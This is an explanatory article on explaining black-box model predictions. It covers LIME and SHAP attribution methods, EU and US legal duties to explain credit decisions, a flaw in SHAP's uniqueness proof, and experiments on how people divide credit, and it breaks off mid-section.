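# Explaining black-box predictions: attribution methods, human intuitions about what each variable contributed, and understanding

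## Why explain a model's prediction after it has been made?

Explaining a black-box prediction means saying afterwards why a complex model produced its output for a particular case. Lenders, employers and courts use such models to approve credit, filter job applicants and estimate who will reoffend, and often nobody involved can trace how the data led to the result. Researchers have therefore built separate procedures that probe a finished model and report how much each fact counted. This work is called explainable AI, or XAI. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) dates the organised field to 2016, when DARPA, the US military's research agency, began funding it. The European Union adopted its data protection regulation the same year, which gave companies a legal reason to want explanations too.

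### From a scorecard to a black box

Suppose a bank turns down a woman's loan application because a predictive model estimated that she was too likely to default. A predictive model is a rule that turns known facts about a case into an estimate of something not yet known. Each fact the model uses, such as her income, her debts, or the number of payments she has made late, is called a feature, or variable. Usually a computer fits the rule to records of past loans, adjusting it until its estimates come close to what those borrowers did.

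Some models are easy to read. A bank might use a scorecard that starts everyone at 50 points, adds 1 point for each €1,000 of yearly income, subtracts 12 for each late payment in the last two years, and requires 70 for a loan. An applicant who earns €38,000 and has paid late twice gets 64 points and no loan. Anyone with the scorecard can see that the late payments took 24 points off her score, and that one fewer late payment or another €6,000 of income would have got her the loan. Such a model needs no separate explanation, and some researchers think banks should use only models of this kind.

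Now the bank replaces the scorecard with a model that averages several hundred decision trees, each a long chain of yes-or-no questions about the same facts. Each step is still simple arithmetic, but there are too many for anyone to say why this applicant got this number. The model is therefore a black box, meaning that people cannot follow how it gets from input to output. Secrecy can also make a model a black box, so even the scorecard is one to an applicant if the bank doesn't disclose it. Afroogh and colleagues add that opacity depends on the person, since a developer may understand a calculation that a doctor or a borrower cannot.

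A post hoc explanation is an account of a trained model's prediction, produced afterwards by a separate procedure. The procedure might change the inputs and measure how the output changes, or fit a small, readable model that imitates the large one. The result is often a list of attributions, one number per feature for its contribution to the prediction. The two best-known methods, SHAP and LIME, both produce such lists. A post hoc explanation lets the bank keep its more accurate model and still get an account of it. But because the account is separate from the model, nothing guarantees that the two match, a problem that could not arise with the scorecard.

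Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation describes the whole model. Across all the bank's customers, for example, income may affect the estimate more than anything else, because most customers have no late payments. A local explanation covers one prediction, and this applicant's late payments may well have outweighed her income. Both explanations can be true, but a local explanation can mislead someone who reads it as a global one. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) gives the example of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image to which a model's output is most sensitive. He warns that changing a single pixel may produce a very different map.

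### What people want explanations for

Lipton's paper was an early attempt to ask why people want explanations. Standard tests of a model need only its predictions and the true outcomes, so a person who has seen the test results and still asks for an explanation must care about something the tests leave out. A firm that hires by algorithm, for instance, wants productive staff but also wants to act ethically and legally, and it can't easily write ethics and legality into the quantity the computer optimises. Lipton found that papers used the same word, "interpretability", but gave quite different reasons for wanting it, some of them conflicting. He concluded that anyone who claims a model is interpretable should define the term, and that anyone who proposes a post hoc method should state its objective and give evidence that the method meets it.

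One reason to explain a prediction is to help someone decide whether to trust it. A loan officer with one application in front of her wants to know whether this is one of the cases the model gets wrong. Lipton notes that if trust means only confidence that the model performs well, a good record of accuracy is enough and an explanation adds nothing. Lipton ties the question of which cases a model gets wrong to whether people should hand over control. A model that errs only where people also err can take over decisions without making them worse, but somebody should keep watching a model that errs on cases people find easy. To help the officer, explanations of wrong predictions have to look different from explanations of right ones. If both kinds read equally well, she will just become more confident in all the predictions, including the wrong ones.

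An explanation used to find a model's faults must meet a stricter standard, because it has to keep even the parts that look absurd. Lipton retells a case that Caruana and colleagues described in 2015, in which a model predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients who also had asthma. The pattern in the records was real, because hospitals had treated asthmatic patients more aggressively and more of them survived. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed care most urgently would have given those patients less of the treatment that had kept them alive. Testing on further records from the same source would not have exposed the problem, because those records contained the same pattern. Someone had to see how the model used asthma, and an explanation altered to match a doctor's expectations would have left that out.

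The refused applicant mostly wants to know what to change. Her late payments took the most points off her scorecard, but she can't undo them. The figure of €6,000 in extra income gives her something to aim for. An accurate list of the largest contributions could leave her without a plan, because the variables that contributed most may be hard to change. Lenders worry that borrowers can raise their scores without becoming more likely to repay. Lipton points out that borrowers can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits while spending exactly as before. If enough people do this, the score no longer predicts repayment well.

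Scientists sometimes hope to learn about the world from a model, but even a perfect account of the model may not be enough. Models learn associations, and an unrecorded cause can produce an association between two things that have no effect on each other. In Lipton's example, flu vaccination can appear to be associated with higher or lower flu risk, depending on whether the data also record old age, infancy and weak immunity. An accurate explanation would show whichever association the model had learned. To find out whether vaccination protects anyone, a researcher would have to draw hypotheses from the explanation and test them by experiment.

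Ten years after Lipton's paper, Afroogh and colleagues describe much the same confusion. They say that some projects serve users who want trust, others developers who want to debug, and others regulators who want accountability, and that these goals are incompatible. They are writing a position paper to change the field's course, so their claims call for some skepticism, but the examples above suggest that they are right on this point. The doctor looking for a fault needs the strange entry about asthma, the borrower needs the one entry she can act on, and there is no reason to expect a single short list to contain both.

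### What the law requires in late 2026

Explanations are also given to meet legal duties, and this purpose has its own standard. Lipton argued that an explanation helps someone contest a decision only if it makes claims that could be false and offers some way to challenge them and have the decision changed if they are. European law has since moved some way towards this standard.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes a decision about them solely by automated means and the effects are legal or similarly serious. Lawyers argued for years over whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, because the word "explanation" appears only in the regulation's non-binding preamble. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that it did. An Austrian mobile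 phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract after Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-assessment firm, automatically rated her a poor risk. The firm claimed a trade secret and told her little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

The Court of Justice held that CK could demand a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted the firm to hand over, among other things, its mathematical formula and the value it gave her on each factor. But the Court said that neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy the duty, because the person affected could not understand either. It suggested that telling her how far a change in her data would have changed the result might be enough. A company cannot refuse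 to explain because its system is complex. If it claims a trade secret, it must show the material to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the interests case by case. The Austrian rule that generally barred requests involving trade secrets therefore could not stand.

The EU's AI Act adds a second right in Article 86. A person whose health, safety or fundamental rights suffer significantly from a decision involving certain high-risk AI systems can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The article applies only where other law does not already provide such a right, so someone in CK's position would probably rely mainly on the GDPR. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect in July 2026 and postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Article 86 is separate from those duties in the text,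 which suggests that it still applies from August 2026. But the right depends on a system counting as high-risk, so it is uncertain how far anyone can use it before the postponed rules apply.

In the United States the duty is older and narrower. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender who refuses credit to give the applicant specific reasons or explain how to get them. These must be the principal reasons, and the lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The rule's official interpretations require the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually scored. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must say so, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. But the lender need not explain how or why the factor counted against the applicant.

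The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer lending, has withdrawn two circulars on how this applies to black-box models. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) had stated that a lender could not use the complexity of its own model as an excuse. It warned in a footnote that post hoc methods only approximate a model, and that a lender must be able to check the approximation, which may be impossible with more opaque models. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that lenders using AI could not simply tick reasons on a sample form if those were not the real reasons. The bureau withdrew both in May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025). It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" and cited compliance burdens, a cutback in its own enforcement, and its view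 that much of its past guidance went beyond the statutes. It raised no specific objection to either circular. Liput's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (2026), a column in the mortgage trade press, reports that the bureau issued a Circular 2026-03 in May 2026, under which lenders must still give specific, accurate reasons and cannot use an uninterpretable model as an excuse. The reported circular's number and message are so close to those of the 2022 circular that Liput may have confused the two, so the report needs confirmation from the bureau.

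American lenders must still give true reasons for their decisions, even when those decisions come from a model they can't read, though the regulator announced in 2025 that it would enforce less. A large revision of Regulation B took effect on July 21, 2026, but the three major changes that the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) describes don't concern this duty. They cover discrimination by effect, the discouragement of applicants, and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The official commentary on the sample forms already stated that ticking the nearest box isn't enough, before the 2023 circular repeated it.

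The two legal systems require different things from an explanation. An accurate list of the main factors could satisfy the American rule without telling CK how the firm used her data. A statement that another €6,000 of income would have changed the result might satisfy the European court, but an American lender who mentioned only income would break the rule if the late payments were the principal reason for the refusal.

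### Faithfulness and plausibility

Nearly all of these purposes depend on faithfulness, which some papers call correctness or fidelity. It means how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. Afroogh and colleagues argue that a post hoc explanation can never be completely faithful, because a second model that matched the first in every respect would be the first model, and if people could read it, there would have been no black box to explain. A post hoc explanation therefore has to leave something out, but what remains can still be correct. For example, "The late payments raised the estimated risk" can be a true statement about a model of any size.

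Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, or how well it matches what they expected. It is easy to mistake for faithfulness, because someone who sees only the explanation can judge only whether it is plausible. CK's case shows how the two can differ. The firm said it had weighted a few facts about her equally, which is easy to understand and sounds reasonable. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing an earlier ruling against the firm, accepted that the firm had told her enough. Yet the information she received, including a score, showed very good credit standing, while the profile sent to the phone company marked her as unable to afford €10 a month. The Vienna court saw clear signs that the firm's account was contrary to the facts. The Court of Justice did not decide whether it was, but ruled that if the two results did differ, the firm had to explain how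 it had arrived at the one sent to the phone company.

The pneumonia model is the reverse case. The statement that asthma lowered the predicted risk is faithful to the model, but a doctor would find it hard to believe.

Lipton worried that developers who adjust an explanation procedure until users are satisfied might unintentionally end up with one that produces "misleading but plausible explanations". He thought that people already explain decisions this way. Universities, for example, have credited admissions decisions to virtues such as leadership when, according to journalists and social scientists, the real basis was often race or sex. Guarding against such explanations takes evidence from outside the explanation itself. The expert in CK's case asked for a list of the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the firm's account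 against its results. The Vienna court reasoned that the right to information would be useless without some way to check, because any company could supply a false account.

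## How is a prediction divided among its variables?

To check whether a list of contributions is faithful, we first need to define a contribution. This is easy for the bank's scorecard because it is a linear model. It multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds the results, so a late payment lowers the score by 12 points at any income. Suppose the bank's average customer earns €45,000 and has 0.5 late payments on record. The average score is then 50 + 45 − 6 = 89, and the refused applicant's 64 is 25 points lower. Her income is €7,000 below average, which accounts for 7 of those points. She has 1.5 more late payments than average, which at 12 points each accounts for the other 18.

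In any linear model, a feature's contribution is its weight times its distance from the average, wᵢ(xᵢ − average xᵢ). The contributions add up to the difference between this prediction and the baseline, which is the average prediction. Multiplying each weight by the raw value also gives numbers that add up, but it compares the applicant with someone whose features are all zero. That comparison can be arbitrary. In an example from *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022), a man's sex contributes 0 to a prediction if the data record men as 0 and −10 if they record men as 1, although the model and the man are the same. The contribution is the same under either coding when the average is the baseline.

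### When features interact

*A unified approach to interpreting model predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, uses a small model in which no feature has a fixed weight. The model gives a patient a sickness score of 5 for a fever alone, 5 for a cough alone, 2 for both and 0 for neither. How much did the fever contribute to the score of a patient who has both?

A fever raises a healthy patient's score by 5, but it lowers the score of a patient who already has a cough by 3, from 5 to 2. The same is true of adding a cough to a fever. Crediting each symptom with its effect alone gives contributions that add up to 10, and crediting each with the difference its removal would make gives a total of −6, but the score of a patient with both symptoms is 2. Neither total matches the score because the symptoms interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on whether the other is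 present. The bank's hundreds of decision trees contain many interactions, since the answer to one question in a tree determines which question comes next.

The problem is older than machine learning. The geneticist Richard Lewontin raised it in *The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes* (1974), where he argued against attempts to say how much of a trait comes from genes and how much from the environment. If two men lay bricks for a wall, we can count each man's bricks to see how much he built. If one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, there is nothing comparable to count. The philosopher Elliott Sober contrasted such cases with physical forces in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility* (1988). When gravity and an electrical force both act on a particle, a physicist can work out what each would do alone, and the two effects add up to the joint effect. Genes and soil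 don't combine like that in a corn plant, because the plant can't grow without both.

More data would not settle how to divide the credit, even though biologists often lack the data to know how a plant would have grown under other conditions. Four numbers describe the whole sickness score model, but they don't determine how much of the 2 belongs to the fever. Any rule for dividing the 2 needs a principle beyond those four numbers.

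### LIME fits a linear model nearby

One response is to replace the complicated model with a linear one that is roughly right for cases similar to the one in question. This is how LIME works, the method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016. As Lundberg and Lee describe it, LIME first turns the case into a row of switches, each either on (the feature is present) or off (it is absent). For a text, each switch might be a word. For a photograph it might be a patch of pixels, and switching it off replaces the patch with an average of its neighbours. LIME then generates many variants of the case with some switches off, runs the black-box model on each, and gives more weight to the variants that are closest to the original. Finally it fits a linear model g to the results:

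g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ

Each z is 1 if its feature is on and 0 if it is off, and each φ is the attribution for one feature. The fit minimises the weighted squared differences between g and the black-box model, plus a complexity penalty that keeps the list of features short.

The sickness score shows how much the attributions depend on the weights. If, purely for illustration, the weight halves each time a symptom is removed, the patient with both symptoms gets weight 4, the two variants with one symptom get weight 2 each, and the variant with no symptoms gets weight 1. Without a complexity penalty, the best fit then gives each symptom an attribution of about −0.33. If all four variants get the same weight, each symptom gets +1 instead. The negative attributions make sense because removing either symptom alone from this patient would raise her score. Neither fit reproduces her actual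 score of 2, since the estimate is 2.9 with unequal weights and 4 with equal weights.

Lundberg and Lee object that LIME's weights are heuristic, chosen because they seemed sensible and not derived from any principle. The choice of weights can matter in larger models too. In *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), Lundberg and Lee used a decision tree with ten features to compare LIME's usual weights with the ones they favoured, and some of the estimated effects changed direction.

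### The Shapley value averages over orders

SHAP is based on a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing what a group of players earn together. Chen and colleagues explain it with a company whose profit on a given day depends on which employees come to work. If the employees arrive one at a time, each gets credit for the change in profit when he or she walks in. That credit may depend on whether the employee arrives early or late, so the employee's Shapley value is the average credit over every possible order of arrival.

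To apply the rule to a model, treat each feature as a player and the model's output as the profit. With n features, the attribution for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every combination S of the other features, including the empty one. The first bracket is the share of all feature orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The second bracket is what feature i adds when it joins S. The value function v is the rule for what the model outputs when only some features are known. This rule is simple in the sickness example, because a missing feature is a symptom the patient doesn't have, but for most models someone has to choose it.

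The fever and the cough can be added to the sickness score in two orders. The fever adds 5 if it comes first and −3 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average of the two, 1. The cough's value is also 1, and the two values sum to 2.

In Lundberg and Lee's other example, three men answer a set of questions and together win one dollar for each question the top scorer gets right. The men, here named Adam, Ben and Carl, get 5, 4 and 0 answers right, so they win $5. The table shows how much each man adds to the winnings for each order in which they could join the group.

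| Order of joining | Adam adds | Ben adds | Carl adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, Ben, Carl | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Adam, Carl, Ben | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben, Adam, Carl | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Ben, Carl, Adam | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Carl, Adam, Ben | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Carl, Ben, Adam | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| **Average** | **3** | **2** | **0** |

Ben gets $2, although the group would have won just as much without him, because he would have won $4 if Adam had not been there. Splitting the first $4 between Adam and Ben, since either could have won it, and giving Adam the last dollar, which only he could have won, leads to the same division. Carl gets nothing because he is a null player, one who adds nothing to any combination. Lundberg and Lee also asked people to divide the credit in both examples, and reported that the participants' answers were closer to the Shapley values than to the results of rival methods.

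### Three axioms and a uniqueness theorem

Averaging over orders is one of many possible rules, and Lundberg and Lee gave a reason to prefer it. They noticed that six existing methods, including LIME, all explain a prediction as a sum of a starting value and one number per feature. They listed three properties that such a sum should have, and claimed that only averaging over orders gives numbers that satisfy all three.

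Local accuracy requires the starting value and the attributions to add up exactly to the model's prediction for the case. Both LIME fits above fail this test.

Missingness requires that a feature absent from the case gets an attribution of zero. For example, if a patient has no cough, none of her score can be attributed to coughing. The condition is weaker than it looks because it doesn't cover features that are present but ignored by the model.

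Under the consistency axiom, a feature's attribution must not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before to every combination of the other features. Without this guarantee, a developer who changed a model to rely more on income might see the attribution for income fall.

The mathematics comes from the economist H. Peyton Young, who proved in 1985 that the Shapley value is the only rule that meets three conditions. Two correspond to local accuracy and consistency. The third, symmetry, requires that two players who add the same amount to every combination get the same credit.

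These conditions allow only one way to divide Adam and Ben's winnings. Carl changes nothing, so he can be left out. Adam adds $5 if he joins first and $1 if he joins after Ben. In a hypothetical second contest, either man alone would win $5 and the two together would win $6. Adam again adds $5 or $1, so the consistency axiom, applied in both directions, requires him to get the same credit in both contests. The two men are interchangeable in the hypothetical contest, so by symmetry they get $3 each. Adam must therefore get $3 in the real contest, and by local accuracy Ben gets the remaining $2. The same argument works for any two players, and Young's proof extends the idea to any number.

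The general formula in Lundberg and Lee's theorem has a slip in its weights. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (Van Batenburg, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, gives a small example in which the contributions from that formula add up to 1 instead of 2. The formula above has the correct weights, as does the version earlier in Lundberg and Lee's paper.

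### Calculating the values

The formula needs the model's output for every combination of features. With 30 features there are more than a billion combinations, so for most models the exact calculation is out of reach. Lundberg and Lee found a shortcut by going back to LIME. If LIME uses a particular set of weights and drops its complexity penalty, the linear model it fits has the Shapley values as its coefficients. The weight for a combination S is

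π(S) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) ]

where C(n, |S|) is the number of combinations of that size. For the combination with every feature present and the one with none, the formula divides by zero, which amounts to an infinite weight. The fitted model therefore has to match the black-box model exactly in those two cases.

For the sickness score, this forces the fitted model to give 0 for no symptoms and 2 for both, so the two attributions must add up to 2. The model should also come as close as possible to the score of 5 for each symptom alone. The errors on those two scores are smallest when each symptom gets an attribution of 1, which is its Shapley value.

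With 15 features, a combination that has just one feature or lacks just one gets a weight of 1/15, while a combination of seven gets about 1/26,000. LIME gives its highest weights to variants that resemble the original case, whereas these weights are as high for an almost empty combination as for an almost complete one. SHAP is therefore less local than LIME. It explains how the prediction got from the baseline to its final value, so a patient who wanted to know what would happen if her cough went away would learn more from the −3 than from the average of 1.

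Kernel SHAP uses this result. It runs the black-box model on a sample of combinations, usually filling in the absent features with values from other cases in the data, and then fits the weighted linear model. Lundberg and Lee tested it on two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its features and one that used 3 of 100. It needed fewer runs of the model to reach a given accuracy than the older approach of sampling random orders. Lundberg and Lee proved the result about the weights only for up to 10 features and checked it on thousands of random models with more. Van Batenburg proves it for any number and notes that game theorists already knew a version of it.

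TreeSHAP is faster but works only on decision trees and on models that add or average many trees. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) uses the fact that many combinations of features end up in the same leaf, the end of a branch, where the tree gives its output. The algorithm goes through each tree once and tracks what share of the combinations of each size reaches each leaf. Where a tree tests a feature that a combination lacks, the algorithm follows both branches and weights them by how many training cases went each way. The number of steps grows with the square of the tree's depth instead of doubling with every added feature. In the paper's test, explaining one prediction from a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features took 0.08 seconds.

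Some methods with SHAP in their name lose the guarantees of the theorem. Deep SHAP, a fast approximation for neural networks from the 2017 paper, calculates Shapley values for small parts of the network and passes the credit backwards from one part to the next. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives the example of a model that multiplies three features together. If all three are 1 in the case and 0 in the baseline, each should get a third of the credit. But if the network multiplies the first two and then multiplies the result by the third, Deep SHAP gives the third feature half and the others a quarter each. If the network starts with the last two, the first feature gets half, even though both networks produce the same output for every input.

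### What the consistency axiom excludes

Lundberg and colleagues use two small tree models to show that popular ways of scoring features break the consistency axiom. Both models estimate a patient's disease risk from fever and cough. Model A gives a risk of 80 if both symptoms are present and 0 otherwise. Model B is the same except that it adds 10 whenever the patient has a cough, so it gives 90 for both symptoms and 10 for a cough alone. So the cough matters more in model B.

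Suppose that each symptom is equally likely to be present or absent and that the two are independent. Model A's average output is then 20. It rises to 40 if we know only that the patient has a fever or only that the patient has a cough, and to 80 if we know both. Each symptom adds 20 if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so SHAP gives each the average, 30. Model B's average output is 25. It rises to 45 if we know only about the fever, to 50 if we know only about the cough, and to 90 if we know about both. The fever still adds 20 or 40 and gets 30, but the cough now adds 25 or 45 and gets 35. SHAP gives the extra credit to the cough, the symptom that gained influence.

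The Saabas method was apparently the only earlier method made specifically for explaining single predictions from trees. It follows the patient's path down the tree and credits each feature with the change in expected output when the tree splits on it. Model A splits on fever first, so fever gets 20 and cough gets 40. In model B, cough is more important, which makes it the more informative feature, so the tree splits on it first. As a result, cough's credit falls from 40 to 25, while fever's rises from 20 to 40.

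Gain, a standard measure of each feature's importance across a whole dataset, does the same. For each feature, it adds up how much the tree's questions about that feature reduce prediction error. If the error is the average squared difference from the true value, cough falls from 800 in model A to 625 in model B, while fever rises from 400 to 800. A developer who used gain to decide which measurements to keep might drop the wrong one. This is a strong practical argument for the consistency axiom, whether or not people find an equal split natural.

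### Does symmetry have to be assumed?

Young's theorem includes symmetry, the equal treatment of equal features, among its conditions, and Lundberg and Lee also listed it when they presented their approach in 2016. In the 2017 paper they left it out, calling it redundant and giving a proof in the supplement. If they were right, anyone who accepts local accuracy, missingness and consistency must also accept symmetry.

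We can test this with the sickness score alone, using one order, fever before cough, for every model. The fever is always credited with what it adds on its own, and the cough with what it adds to the fever. For the patient with both symptoms, the fever gets 5 and the cough gets −3.

Local accuracy holds because 5 − 3 = 2, and missingness holds as long as absent symptoms get zero. Consistency also holds, because the cough's credit is the amount it adds to one combination, the fever alone. If the cough adds at least as much to every combination in a new model as it did in the old one, it adds at least as much to that combination, so its credit can't fall. The division therefore satisfies all three properties but is not the Shapley value. It violates only symmetry, since the fever and the cough have the same effects but get different credit.

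So the claim is false, as several people have pointed out. Sundararajan and Najmi gave a counterexample of the same kind in an appendix, using a product of three features in which the last one gets all the credit. Van Batenburg proves each step for a rule that credits features in a fixed order. In *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information*, a comment published on his own website, Aaron Fisher showed that any weighting of the possible orders satisfies local accuracy and the consistency axiom, provided no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. A fixed order is the simplest case.

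Fisher and van Batenburg both trace the error to the ninth equation of the supplement's proof. Van Batenburg says that Lundberg and Lee claim just before this equation that swapping two features gives the result they need, but that the swap is legitimate only if symmetry already holds. Fisher says they implicitly assumed that the names of the features can't affect the explanation. That assumption is at least as strong as the one they wanted to do without.

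The three properties also allow much stranger rules. One such rule starts with the Shapley values and, whenever both symptoms are present, adds 10 points to the fever and subtracts 10 from the cough, whatever the model. The total stays the same, and so does every comparison between two models, because both models get the same adjustment. The rule therefore has all three properties, yet it gives the fever 10 points even in a model that ignores fever.

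The theorem is easy to repair by adding symmetry and applying both symmetry and the consistency axiom only to the features present in the case. Van Batenburg proves that the Shapley value is then the only rule that satisfies symmetry and the three properties. The restriction is needed because an absent feature must get zero even if it would have had the same effect as a present one. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) derives the Shapley value from a different set of four conditions, including anonymity, a form of equal treatment. Each version of the theorem picks out one rule only after someone has fixed the value function.

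The error also affects how Lundberg and colleagues explain their tree example. They write that the Saabas method breaks the consistency axiom because it considers only a single order, but the method breaks it because that order changes when the tree changes. If fever is credited first in both trees, it gets 20 in each, and the credit for the cough rises from 40 in model A to 45 in model B, as it should.

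The correction makes little difference to everyday use of SHAP. The software calculates the same numbers as before, and most people would agree that a division of 5 and −3 between two interchangeable symptoms is arbitrary. The correction matters more for the argument that SHAP is the only acceptable method. Splitting a joint effect evenly is one answer to the problem that Lewontin and Sober raised, and it follows from the theorem because the theorem assumes symmetry. The proof therefore gives no reason to split joint effects evenly to someone who doubts that they should be.

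Fisher gives a reason to doubt that all orders should count equally in some cases. In his example, an analyst estimates the probability that a health-care worker has COVID-19. Before any tests, the estimate is 10%. The worker has no dry cough, has a fever, and tests positive on a nasal swab, which together bring the estimate to 98%. Learning about the fever first raises the estimate by 10 points, but learning about it after the positive swab raises it by only 3, because the estimate is already high. Averaged over all six orders, the fever gets about 7 points. But in practice, staff check for a fever and a cough before they take a swab. If only the two orders with the swab last count, the fever gets 10 points, which better measures what the temperature check contributed when staff did it.

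Fisher points out that in Shapley's setting, the order in which players join doesn't matter once the cost of recruiting each one is subtracted from what the team earns. The cost of a swab can't be subtracted from a prediction in this way, because the cost is in dollars and the prediction is a probability. A hospital that wants its explanations to reflect the order in which it runs its tests can use unequal weights and still keep all three properties in the 2017 theorem.

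## Do people divide credit the way the Shapley value does?

Lundberg and Lee defended SHAP on two grounds. One was the uniqueness theorem, and the other was that SHAP's scores agree with the way people assign credit. They assumed that a good explanation of a model should match the one a person who understands the model would give. To find out what such people would say, they gave two very small problems to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small payments.

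### What SHAP's developers tested

One group of 30 people divided the sickness score of 2 between the fever and the cough. Another group of 52 divided the $5 quiz winnings among Adam, Ben and Carl. Lundberg and Lee compared the most common answer to each problem with the scores from SHAP and two rivals, LIME and DeepLIFT (a method for neural networks that measures each input against a reference value). They reported that people's answers agreed much more strongly with SHAP than with the other methods.

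Agreement on the sickness score is weak evidence that people divide credit the way the Shapley value does, because the two symptoms have identical effects. Any rule that treats them alike and splits exactly 2 points between them gives each 1 point. Someone who halves the score without considering the order in which symptoms might arrive will get the same answer as the Shapley value.

The money problem is a better test, since an equal split would give each man $1.67 and the Shapley value gives them $3, $2 and nothing. But someone could reach the Shapley numbers more easily by paying the men in proportion to their 5, 4 and 0 correct answers and rounding to whole dollars. Before rounding, Adam would get $2.78 and Ben $2.22.

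In another study in 2018, Lundberg and colleagues showed 34 people model A, the simpler of the two disease-risk trees, and asked them to divide the 60-point rise from the average risk to the risk of a patient with both symptoms. They could enter any numbers. The most common answer was 30 points for each symptom, which matches the SHAP values. Fewer people gave more to the fever, which the tree tests first, and fewer still gave more to the cough.

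The symptoms are interchangeable in this tree too, so splitting the credit equally again gives the Shapley value. Answers for model B could have shown whether people were doing more than splitting equally, because an equal split there gives each symptom 32.5 points, while SHAP gives the cough more than the fever. But Lundberg and colleagues report answers only for model A.

In all three problems, people may therefore have followed a simple rule, dividing credit in proportion to what each contributor achieves alone. This rule gives the same answer as the Shapley value in the two medical problems, and the same answer after rounding in the money problem. LIME and DeepLIFT were the wrong alternatives to test for finding out what rule people follow, because nobody had proposed that people calculate credit the way LIME does.

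The 2017 paper also reports only the most common answer to each problem. In a group of 30, that answer might have come from 25 people or from eight, and these results would support very different claims about human intuition.

Another difficulty is that participants could see everything the models did. Lundberg and Lee's standard is the judgement of people who understand the model, but nobody understands a black-box model. The evidence therefore has to come from models too simple to need SHAP. It would apply to models with hundreds of trees if people followed the Shapley value in general, but not if they followed another rule that happens to give the same answer when there are two matching symptoms. Experiments with a wider range of problems can help show which rule people follow.

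### Sharing what a group has earned

De Clippel and Rozen (2019), in *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory*, asked people with no stake to divide money among three others. In the first version of the experiment, the three recipients answered trivia questions to fill "electronic baskets" with imaginary objects, such as a bicycle frame or a left shoe. A basket was worth nothing alone, but two or three together could contain a complete bicycle or a pair of shoes. The people dividing the money saw how much each combination of baskets was worth and decided how to share the value of all three. The researchers then picked one decision at random and paid the recipients accordingly.

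The second version had no quiz, and the researchers handed out the same baskets at random. The third version replaced the baskets with a story about three musicians who can perform as a duo or a trio but not as soloists. Across the three versions, 286 people divided money.

In one of the stories, the trio earns $900. The first and second musicians could earn $800 as a duo, the first and third $600, and the second and third $400. The Shapley value is $400 for the first musician, $300 for the second and $200 for the third. On average, participants gave them $374, $296 and $231. They gave more to the musicians who contributed more, but the differences were smaller than under the Shapley value.

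The same thing happened throughout the experiment, and one formula describes the averages well:

payment = equal share + δ × (Shapley value − equal share)

If δ is 0, everyone gets the same amount, and if δ is 1, everyone gets their Shapley value. The best-fitting δ was 0.37 both with and without the quiz, and 0.61 for the musicians. The journal version, de Clippel and Rozen (2022), still uses this mixture to describe the data.

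The formula accounts for at least 97% of the variation in average payments but only 21% to 48% of the variation in individual ones, because people disagreed. De Clippel and Rozen assigned each participant whichever δ fit best out of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. In the quiz version, about 38% of participants came out as equal splitters and 5% as followers of the pure Shapley value. In the version with musicians, which was the most favourable to the Shapley value, each group made up about 20%.

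Participants departed most clearly from the Shapley value by giving money to null players, who contribute nothing. In one game, two recipients could earn $60 together and the third added nothing. In the quiz version, participants gave the third recipient $11.34 on average, and only 35% gave nothing. In the version about musicians, they gave the third musician an average of $95 out of $600, and 27% gave nothing.

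### Players who can earn something alone

None of these recipients could earn anything alone. But a feature can often change a prediction by itself. On the bank's scorecard, for example, a late payment lowers an applicant's score whatever her income. In *Testing Axioms Against Human Reward Divisions in Cooperative Games*, D'Eon and Larson (2020) therefore varied what each player could earn without the others.

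D'Eon and Larson recruited participants on Mechanical Turk and removed those who rushed or gave nonsensical answers, which left 75 in the first experiment and 74 in the second. Each participant saw a series of tables showing how much gold three characters, Alice, Bob and Charlie, could earn alone, in pairs and all together in an online video game. The three always ended up playing together and earning 60 pieces, which the participant divided among them with sliders. The software accepted only answers that used up all the gold.

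In one game, Alice can earn 30 pieces alone, and Bob and Charlie can earn 15 each. Alice and Bob earn 60 as a pair, Alice and Charlie earn 30, and Bob and Charlie earn 45. The table shows how much each character adds when joining the group first, second or last. A character who joins second may be joining either of the other two, so the middle row gives the average of the two cases.

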